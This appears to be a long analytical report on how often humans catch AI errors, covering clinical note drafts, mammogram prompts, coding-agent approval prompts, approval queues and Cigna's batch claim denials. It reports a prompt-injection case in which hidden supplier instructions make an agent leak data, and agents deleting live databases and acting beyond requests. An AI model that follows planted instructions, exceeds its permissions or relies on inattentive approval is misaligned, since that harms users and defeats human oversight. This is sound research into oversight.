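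Five out of six is 83 percent, but the evidence is thin. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 44 to 97 percent, and it accounts only for differences between physicians. All six reviewed the same error, and an error about a splint may be easier to notice than a wrong dose. The physicians had also written up every case by hand earlier in the experiment, so they may have remembered the details better than a doctor editing a draft at the end of a busy shift, though that doctor would have met the patient.

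Reviewers took a median of 32 seconds to finish each note with the AI draft, compared with 69.5 seconds by hand. So they can catch an invented detail quickly if they know what happened.

Their other edits did not clearly improve accuracy. Three other physicians, who did not know how each note had been written, rated the raw drafts 4.45 for correctness on a five-point scale, the edited drafts 4.38, and handwritten notes 4.20. Completeness also fell slightly after editing, although the notes became more concise. The raters often disagreed about correctness, and the differences in correctness and completeness were not significant when the researchers used only the first rating for each case. Still, a catch rate measures only what happens to bad outputs, so it does not count true sentences that a reviewer deletes.

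Reviewers can also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent, those without it 74 percent, and the model alone 92 percent. The trial did not establish why physicians with access scored lower than the model alone, but its researchers suggested that some had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression. If that is right, teaching doctors to be more suspicious of AI could help them catch more of its errors but make them less accurate overall.

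O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about review in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 real past cases of suspected inherited heart disease. Two of them assessed each case, one with help from AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI, and one without. Those who used AMIE reported a clinically significant hallucination (invented medical content) in 6.5 percent of cases. In one, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that the imaging report didn't mention, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it.

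O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that, with a cardiologist in charge, "hallucinations are most often identified". But the 6.5 percent includes only hallucinations that cardiologists noticed and reported, so it would leave out any invented finding that a cardiologist believed.

The trial gives a rough idea of how many significant hallucinations the cardiologists could have missed. Specialists who did not know which assessments had used AI found clinically significant errors in 14 of the 107 assisted ones (13.1 percent). If none of these errors came from AMIE, the cardiologists may have caught all seven significant hallucinations. If all 14 did, they caught seven out of 21. The actual catch rate is probably somewhere in between, but the trial doesn't establish it.

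The study shows that cardiologists working with AMIE did better than cardiologists working alone. The specialists found significant errors in 24.3 percent of the unassisted assessments, nearly twice the rate in the assisted ones. The cardiologists could check AMIE's text against the original scans and recordings, and they could also question the system.

### Who corrected the dictated notes

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. The study behind these figures had two rounds of review, and most of the improvement came before a doctor saw the text.

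*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians in Massachusetts and Colorado dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with their own careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care.

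| Version of the note | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors | Errors of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The transcriptionists cut significant errors by 91 percent. The physicians then cut the remaining errors by 49 percent, from 41 to 21. These are net figures, since an editor can add one mistake while removing another, but they are the closest we can get to a catch rate from these counts.

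The physicians' 49 percent is probably the better guide to AI-drafted notes, because hospitals that use such software often expect the doctor to be the only reviewer. It may be a little pessimistic, since the physicians saw only errors that a professional had already missed, and those were presumably harder to find than the rest. A physician reviewing the raw text would have caught some of the easier errors too, but would also have had about 18 times as many errors to get through.

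The transcriptionists have an advantage because their job is to compare the text with the recording, whereas a physician who reads the finished note usually relies on her memory of what she said. The median physician signed 23 hours and 25 minutes after the note came back, by which time she may have seen many other patients. The slowest took 146 days. These are waiting times, and nobody recorded how long the physicians spent reading.

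The kinds of error that physicians fixed also suggest that they relied on how the text looked. Software sometimes produces nonsense, such as "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5 d". Physicians reduced these nonsense errors from 31 to 12, or by 61 percent, but reduced inserted words by only 18 percent and missing words by 24 percent. A misplaced passage about neck veins makes a reader stop, while a sentence with an extra "no" can read normally and mean the opposite. Most of these errors were too small to affect care, so the percentages are better evidence of how physicians read than of how much harm they prevented.

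Even people whose only task is to find errors miss some. Two trained annotators independently marked errors in 33 of the notes and found 329 between them, but only 171 of these appeared on both lists. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor slips in ordinary English, but 32 involved clinical information.

### What a draft leaves out

One error in Zhou and colleagues' sample survived both rounds of review. A physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The resulting order for oxycodone every four hours looked normal.

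A reviewer can find something the AI has invented by checking whether each sentence in the draft is true. To find an omission, she has to start from the recording, the patient's file or her own memory and notice what the draft is missing. If she reads only the draft, she can check every sentence correctly and still approve a note that leaves out an allergy.

O'Kane and colleagues make the same point and cite estimates of how often each error occurs. Language models invented 1.47 percent of the sentences in their notes and left out the content of 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts. According to the cited sources, 44 percent of the inventions and 16.7 percent of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or care. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.5 serious inventions per 1,000 note sentences and 5.8 serious omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences.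 Since a transcript is usually much longer than the note, a typical note may well have more serious omissions than serious inventions.

Song and colleagues' audit found six omissions in the 50 drafts but checked them against the physicians' handwritten notes, not the edited drafts, so it gives no catch rate for omissions. In 21 of the 36 handwritten notes for these cases, the physician had left out the same item as the AI. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing details were unimportant. That may be true, but the overlap also means that a physician who tends to leave out a detail is unlikely to notice when the AI does too.

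Breast screening provides more direct evidence. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. With the prompts, the median reader found 39 percent of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, compared with 71 percent when reading the same cases unaided. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers treat an unmarked area as a sign that there is nothing to find.

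Sometimes an omission leaves the reviewer with nothing to check. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez cites an independent evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A doctor can reject a false alert, but a missed case produces no alert to assess, so the hold share is low and reading the alerts more carefully doesn't help. Doctors also couldn't easily tell how badly the model was performing, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

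### How much of a draft anyone checks

In the experiments, people are shown an output and asked to make a decision, but in everyday work, some AI drafts may go into a patient's file after little more than a glance.

For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Of 315 people invited, 145 replied, and the researchers analysed 126 of the replies. Fifty-six people used AI at least weekly to prepare clinical documents, mostly referral letters and discharge summaries, and nearly all of them used ChatGPT. On average, these users said they checked 70.3 percent of the AI outputs line by line before adding them to the record.

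If 30 percent of outputs never get a line-by-line reading, even perfect readers can catch only about 70 percent of the errors that require one. They might catch more by choosing the riskier documents to read closely. But people who trusted AI more tended to check less, with a modest correlation of −0.31, so personal confidence may influence the choice as much as risk does. The 70 percent figure is also self-reported, and few people understate how much they check, so the true share may be lower.

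Thirty-six of the 56 users, or 64.3 percent, had found at least one error that could have affected a patient if it had gone into the record. Reviewers do catch serious mistakes, but this figure doesn't measure how many they miss, and users who never check would accurately report that they had seen none.

Editing records offer a less subjective measure. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note, in July and August 2024. The vendor supplied the share of words that physicians changed in each of 960 notes. The median was 9 percent, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9 percent) unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent.

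A physician may read a note and leave it unedited because nothing needs fixing. The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors, usually within hours of the visit, and found nothing wrong with 68 percent of them, which suggests that many of the 143 unedited notes needed no changes. Heavy editing is just as ambiguous, since a physician may rewrite every sentence in her own style and still leave a wrong dose in place.

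In 5.3 percent of the rated drafts, the physicians found an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed, and another omitted a CT scan that she had discussed. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 notes from those two months contained a serious error before review. About 67 of those errors would have remained in patients' files if physicians caught five in six, as in Seoul, or about 200 if they caught half, as with the dictated notes. The real number of serious errors may be higher, because the physicians could count only the ones they noticed.

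### References to works that don't exist

Academic publishing has a similar problem. Some researchers use language models to help write papers, and the models sometimes invent references. Some invented references have passed peer review, in which other experts assess a paper before a journal publishes it.

Peer reviewers can miss invented references, even though these should be among the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can search for the title. Reviewers usually concentrate on the methods and the argument, and few have time to look up every item in a long list. Their expertise may not help much, because a specialist who sees an unfamiliar title by a familiar name, in a journal she knows, may assume she missed the article when it came out.

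Counts of fabricated references in published papers include only those that reviewers missed, so they have the same gap as the lists of AI incidents. A journal could calculate a catch rate because it keeps the original version of each manuscript. It would have to look up the references in all its submissions, including those it rejected, and work out what share of the fabricated references its reviewers had flagged.

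A reference can be real but say something quite different from what the paper claims, as with the three cases that Judge Neals's opinion misdescribed. These errors are harder to catch than false titles because a reviewer has to read the source, so her catch rate for them could be far lower.

### How often the AI is wrong

Several of the worst results come from tests with unusually many errors. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists a wrong suggestion for 30 percent of the main set of mammograms, and the physicians in Pakistan who received faulty advice got it in half their cases. Researchers include this many errors to keep the tests a practical size. If only one suggestion in 100 were wrong, each radiologist would have to read more than 1,000 mammograms to see 12 errors.

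This exaggerates the damage to overall accuracy. The table below applies the radiologists' measured results to different error rates, assuming they would respond to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment.

| Wrong suggestions | Overall accuracy, inexperienced | Overall accuracy, very experienced | Wrong suggestions the very experienced fail to correct, per 1,000 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
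| 30% | 62% | 71% | 164 |
| 5% | 77% | 80% | 27 |
| 1% | 79% | 82% | 5 |

At an error rate of 1 percent, overall accuracy is almost the same as with an AI that is never wrong, but the very experienced radiologists' catch rate is 45.5 percent in every row. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would not see that its reviewers missed more than half of the AI's errors.

The catch rate probably wouldn't stay the same, however, and this may bias the results in the opposite direction. People who repeatedly see the AI make obvious mistakes learn to check it, so a test full of errors should make reviewers more alert than they would be at work. Lijo's formula for checking time also implies this, since even a sensible reviewer spends less time on each draft as errors become rarer and so catches a smaller share of them. If so, the radiologists' catch rates would be even lower in a real clinic.

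Other features of these tests push the catch rate down. Dratsch and colleagues built up readers' trust by first giving them ten correct suggestions in a row, and no patient would suffer if a reader was careless. Researchers who plant errors may also choose more convincing ones than an AI would produce. Nobody has measured how these effects balance out, so the figures are better evidence that skilled people follow wrong advice than of how often they do so at work.

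The studies of Seoul's discharge notes and the dictated notes partly avoid this problem because the software made the errors itself, at its own rate. But that left few errors to learn from. Song and colleagues' drafts contained only one fabrication, and in 217 notes, Zhou and colleagues found 41 significant errors that reached a physician.

Clinical trials can show whether doctors and AI do better together, even when few of the AI's errors are detected. The largest trial that Sánchez reviews, a Swedish breast-screening trial called MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

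Radiologists can therefore accept some of an AI's mistakes and still find more cancers with its help, if the AI is right often enough. That accuracy also makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch. If an AI is wrong on one mammogram in 100, a radiologist who agrees with every suggestion out of habit will be right 99 times for each error she lets through.

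## What people catch when they approve an agent's actions

A person who approves an agent's action usually sees a line or two of text and has to work out what the action will do, whereas a radiologist who checks an AI's reading has the mammogram in front of her. In three experiments from 2026 in which bad requests were mixed with harmless ones, people who saw an ordinary approval prompt caught between 14 and 60 percent of the bad requests. The lowest figure comes from the largest experiment, which Anthropic commissioned and then cited as a reason to ask its users for approval less often.

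### What an approval prompt shows

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for approval by default before doing either, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

An approval prompt shows a command, but the user needs to know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a prompt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission to run a script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error message if it doesn't, replaces the word and searches for the result. The script changes one word, but the user has to read several instructions in a programming language to find that out. The prompt also offered to stop asking about the editing command, which can change other files too.

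Sometimes even an expert can't tell from a command what it will do. Programmers use "cargo build" to compile Rust software, but if the project relies on a malicious outside package, the command can let that package read the user's login keys. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on automatic approval for coding agents, uses pairs of test tasks with the same request and command, where the command starts a harmful tool in one task and a harmless tool in the other. Automatic approvers that judged only the text blocked both, and a person who saw only the text couldn't tell them apart either.

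In other cases the command is clear, but the user needs to remember what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so the user would have to know where the file's contents came from to see the problem.

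The paper tested how much this missing information matters. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Twenty saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action, and they approved 66 of 120 forbidden requests, a catch rate of 45 percent. Another 20 saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. They caught 67.5 percent, but their median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16.

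### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

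The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. They blocked it about 17 percent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is harder to know whether people would behave the same way on their own computers.

The testers had little reason to be careful, since the files weren't theirs and no real project was at risk. Some may have reasonably decided that a destructive command didn't matter in a test environment, which the study would have counted as a miss. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82 percent of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. This suggests that people would catch more than 13.6 percent when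 their own work is at risk.

Other features of the study could have raised the catch rate. The testers knew someone was watching, which tends to make people more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a dangerous command in real use may look as routine as "cargo build".

Anthropic's account doesn't list the commands or describe the testers' experience. They are described as professional testers in the text but as developers in a chart caption, which matters because someone who can't read a command can't recognise the danger in it. The account also doesn't give the share of harmless prompts that the testers rejected. If they rejected 13 percent of those too, the 13.6 percent figure would reflect random refusals rather than skill at spotting danger.

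Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the study while announcing that an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands, would replace most approval prompts by default. This interest is a reason to want a replication, though it doesn't mean the count of 143 is wrong.

Nobody appears to have published another study with the same design. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't lead to safe behaviour, and he doesn't dispute the testers' catch rate. He has doubts about the automatic check, and asks for independent confirmation of how well it resists instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

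The fall in the catch rate from 17 to 5 percent is less certain than the overall figure, because Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor decided when the dangerous prompt would appear. Testers who click without reading get through prompts faster, so they may be more likely to reach the fiftieth. Suppose careful testers always block 25 percent of dangerous commands, careless ones always block 3 percent, and nobody gets tired. The catch rate would still fall from 17 to 5 percent if careful testers made up 64 percent of those who saw the command early and only 9 percent of those who saw it late. Such a large difference between the groups seems unlikely, so some of the decline is probably real. To measure the effect of fatigue properly, researchers would have to give everyone the same number of prompts and place the dangerous one at random.

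In May and June 2026, Anthropic also examined real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. People therefore let harmful actions through even when the damage is real. But like a list of incidents, the figure leaves out the harmful actions that users stopped, and it doesn't cover unflagged sessions.

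### A higher catch rate with plain language

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people without a software background blocked far more. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in everyday language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. The study was independently funded, and Yan registered the analysis plan before collecting the main data.

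The 34 participants who had to review every action blocked an average of 59.6 percent of the seven unrequested actions and approved 94.1 percent of the actions the task required. Among the unrequested actions, 30 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The airport call was hardly dangerous, and excluding it raises the share of unrequested actions blocked to 68 percent.

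| Experiment | Reviewers who saw the prompts | Bad requests | Catch rate | Harmless or required requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |

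The amateurs in the table had higher catch rates than the professionals, but their conditions differed too much to conclude that they are better reviewers. The amateurs saw far more bad requests, and frequent errors tend to keep a reviewer alert, as with the radiologists. They also answered only 12 or 18 prompts. Yan's participants had just answered questions about how they would want an agent to handle spending, deletion and private data, which may have prepared them for the actions they needed to stop.

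The wording of the prompts probably helped as well. Most people know whether they want a stranger to read their messages, but far fewer know what a line of shell script will do. None of the three experiments changed only the wording, so they can't show how much of the difference it explains.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. It says most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

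The approval rate alone can't show how many dangerous commands a reviewer catches. If one approval prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of prompts. Someone who approves everything without looking catches no dangerous commands, but their approval rate is only a tenth of a percentage point higher.

Real users also reject harmless prompts, perhaps because the agent is about to do something pointless. The table below assumes 100,000 prompts, 100 of them dangerous, and users who reject 3 percent of the harmless ones.

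| Catch rate | Dangerous commands approved, out of 100 | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 96.9% |
| 13.6% | 86 | 97.0% |
| 0% | 100 | 97.0% |

All three rows fit Anthropic's figure, so evidence of inattention has to come from tests such as the one with the paid testers. A change in the approval rate over time is just as hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 percent. Users may have become less careful since then, or the agent may make fewer requests that deserve a refusal.

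### Why plans may get more scrutiny

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Anthropic presents this as a sign that users think harder about plans. That may be true, but plans may also deserve rejection more often than commands, because a plan covers a whole task and can be wrong in many ways. Rejecting a plan can also be a normal way to improve it.

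There are still good reasons to expect users to scrutinize a plan more closely than a permission prompt. A plan arrives before the work begins, while the user is thinking about the task, whereas a permission prompt interrupts them while they are doing something else. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

Users also know more about what a plan should contain than about what a command will do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working.

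| Reason for stepping in | Developers who chose it |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had asked | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

A developer can often spot the first two problems in a plan because she knows what she wanted. The last two depend on what a command does to specific files. These two problems may also be less common, so the table doesn't prove that developers overlook them.

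Checking plans more closely wouldn't make up for approving commands carelessly. No sensible plan would have listed the deletion of PocketOS's live database, and a plan to "clean up the test data" can look fine even if the agent later connects to the wrong database. Anthropic doesn't report a test with errors planted in plans, so the 39 percent measures only how often people reject plans, and how often they catch bad ones is unknown.

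### How practitioners say they review

*Let the Agent Do It?* comes closer to describing what people do with ordinary prompts. Between June and August 2026, its researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents. They then based a survey on the interviews. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| How they handle permission requests | Share of 107 respondents |
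|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

These shares overlap because people use several methods. Most respondents (76.6 percent) said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but people will still hurry past a risky request if its prompt looks routine, as "cargo build" does.

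A third of respondents admitted they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. Deadlines also matter. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said they decided to test whether it worked without reading any of it.

The respondents were volunteers, more than half of them from Sweden and Brazil, and all the answers are self-reports. A comparison with Anthropic's testers gives some reason to doubt those answers. If 47.7 percent of the testers had also read carefully, and nobody else had caught anything, the careful readers would still have caught only about 29 percent of the dangerous commands. So unless the testers were much more careless than the respondents, either people overstate how carefully they read, or careful reading often misses dangerous commands.

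Wu and colleagues found that people who check an agent's code carefully may still pay little attention to its actions. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Careful code review can miss an action such as uploading a password file, which may leave no trace in the finished code.

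Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Seventy percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

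Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. The survey can't establish whether inspecting diffs makes developers more careful or whether careful developers are more likely to inspect them. The sample should also be treated with some caution, since the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions and discarded most of the others because respondents had apparently rushed through the questions.

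### When users switch the prompts off

Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Sixty-two percent of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

Others write rules that approve certain commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule by hand. A rule can be much broader than it looks. For example, permission to run any Python code lets the agent delete files without using the usual delete command. Anthropic considers such rules nearly equivalent to approving every command.

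This lowers the hold share, since a user can't catch an action that never produces a prompt. If harmful actions were equally common in all sessions, prompts would cover at most 75 percent of them. With the testers' catch rate, users would stop about a tenth:

0.75 × 0.136 = 0.10

The true hold share could be lower because of the approval rules. But some users may switch the prompts off mainly where little can go wrong, such as in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach.

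*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows how often reported accidents involve missing prompts. It draws on 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or exposing files. Most came from GitHub's issue pages, where users report software faults. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and checked its work.

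The user's part in approval was judged to have contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, so there was no review. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Some cases involved both problems.

Like other incident lists, these reports can't provide a catch rate. They may also understate how often people carelessly approve a clear prompt, since few users would admit this in a complaint about the software.

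In reports that made clear when the user learned of the harm, 83 percent of users noticed it immediately. That share is probably too high, because people can't report damage they never discover. Still, it suggests that users often recognise harm easily once they see what an action has done, which may not be clear from the command alone. By then it may be too late to undo the harm. Of the incidents and attacks where it was clear whether recovery was possible, 40 percent involved losses that nobody could fully reverse.

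A user may also turn off a safeguard for one job and leave it off for the next. One user of Cursor, the coding program involved in the PocketOS deletion, turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

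## Approval queues: workload, waiting time and fatigue

In most tests of approval prompts, one person watches one agent. An organisation with many agents collects their requests in a queue, where a request may wait behind dozens of others. If requests arrive faster than people can read them carefully, the organisation has to let them wait, read them less carefully or let some through without review.

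### From arrival to decision

Suppose the coffee wholesaler now runs several sales agents and holds every customer email for approval. At 2:00 an agent submits a reply that leaks a competitor's discount, and six drafts are already waiting. The sales manager spends about five minutes on each draft. If she reviews them in order of arrival, she opens the reply with the leak at about 2:30.

The software could order the queue by risk instead. If it moved any draft naming another customer to the front, the leak would reach her by 2:05, after the draft she is already reading. But every draft that moves ahead delays the others, so a leak the software doesn't flag would wait longer.

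If an assistant shares the work, the software also has to assign each draft to someone. Giving the next draft to whoever is free keeps the queue short, but only the manager knows about the confidentiality promise, so the draft that would break it should wait for her even if the assistant is free.

Whoever opens the draft reads it and approves, edits, rejects or escalates it. An assistant with doubts can pass it to the manager, but it then joins another queue while the original time limit keeps running. If the limit is 15 minutes and the assistant opened the draft after 12, the manager has three minutes at most. An assistant who knows this may approve a draft despite having doubts, to avoid delaying it.

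### Why a busy reviewer misses deadlines

A standard result in queueing theory gives the chance that a single reviewer finishes an item in time. If λ (lambda) items arrive in an average hour and she can clear μ (mu) an hour, her chance of finishing an item within t hours of its arrival is:

1 − e^(−(μ−λ)t)

The result assumes that items arrive at random, independently of one another, and that reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the reviewer takes items in order of arrival, never has a break, and reads every item even if its window has closed. The arrival rate λ must be smaller than the reading rate μ, or the queue grows without limit.

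The table applies the formula to a sales manager who can clear 12 emails an hour, with a review window of 15 minutes.

| Emails arriving per hour | Share of her time spent reading | Average time from arrival to decision | Finished within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67% | 15 minutes | 63% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 39% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 12% |

Even at eight emails an hour, when she is idle a third of the time, more than a third of her decisions come too late. Emails arrive in clusters, and she can't use the quiet time before a cluster to review drafts that haven't been written yet. At 11.5 emails an hour, 92 arrive in an eight-hour day and she can clear 96, so an employer who looks only at daily totals could easily miss the problem.

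If a second, equally fast reviewer shared the 11.5 emails, the two would finish 91 percent of them within 15 minutes, but each would have nothing to read about half the time. An employer who wants quick decisions has to pay for that idle time.

The manager can also handle urgent emails without any help if she reviews the riskiest ones first. If the software marks two emails an hour as urgent and she stops whatever she is reading to handle them, she finishes 92 percent of them in time. The other emails then take an average of 2 hours 24 minutes instead of two hours.

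Real queues can perform better or worse than the formula predicts. If emails leave the queue when their window closes, the manager stops spending time on expired ones and finishes many more of the others. But an agent that submits 40 replies at once creates a much worse backlog than 40 replies arriving at random times would.

### Reading faster to keep up

The formula uses a fixed reading speed, but a reviewer with a long queue can hurry. She then finishes more emails in time but finds fewer of the errors in them. The next table combines the two effects at 11.5 emails an hour, using the detection law with an average of five minutes to find an error. It assumes that reading times vary only with email length, so she is equally thorough with every email.

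| Average reading time | Emails finished within 15 minutes | Leaks she catches in what she reads | Leaks stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12% | 63% | 7% |
| 4 minutes | 58% | 55% | 32% |
| 3 minutes | 88% | 45% | 40% |
| 2 minutes | 99% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 minute | Nearly 100% | 18% | 18% |

If the system releases emails when their review window closes, it makes sense for the reviewer to hurry a little, and she does best at about three minutes per email. If emails wait until she decides, hurrying only lowers her catch rate. If she took five minutes over each email, she would stop 63 percent of the leaks, but customers would wait two hours on average for a reply.

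A supervisor who tracks only late decisions would see an improvement in every row, even the last, where the manager stops fewer than half as many leaks as she did at three minutes. Software automatically records late decisions but not the leaks she approved, so employers can easily reward speed but have trouble noticing the additional leaks it causes.

### Denials signed in batches

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software, PxDx, compared the code for each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on an approved list, the claim went to one of the doctors to sign the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

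According to an internal spreadsheet, one director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, but those two months contain only 1,416, so nobody could have read all the files.

Cigna's reviews were cursory from the start, rather than becoming so as the queue grew. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created the system, told ProPublica that manual review of every denial would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Cigna sent directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had handled. Debbie Day, a former director, alleges that Cigna timed reviews and used speed to decide raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Cigna denied using the scorecards to track individual doctors' work.

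Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and said PxDx speeds up payments to doctors. In a longer reply, Cigna says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. The patient has already had the treatment, and the clinic can appeal or resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also says most patients pay nothing extra after a denial. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. In its longer reply, Cigna doesn't say how long that review takes.

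Cigna also says that PxDx involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but it is a fixed rule rather than AI. A bad rule makes the same mistake on every claim it covers, so checking the rule carefully once could do more good than signing off on thousands of claims. With a language model, reviewers have to look at individual outputs because the mistakes vary from one to the next.

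Nobody has published the share of these denials that were wrong, so we can't calculate a catch rate from this case. ProPublica describes one denial, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency, that an outside reviewer overturned seven months after the test. Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 percent would, which would make most of the denials permanent in practice.

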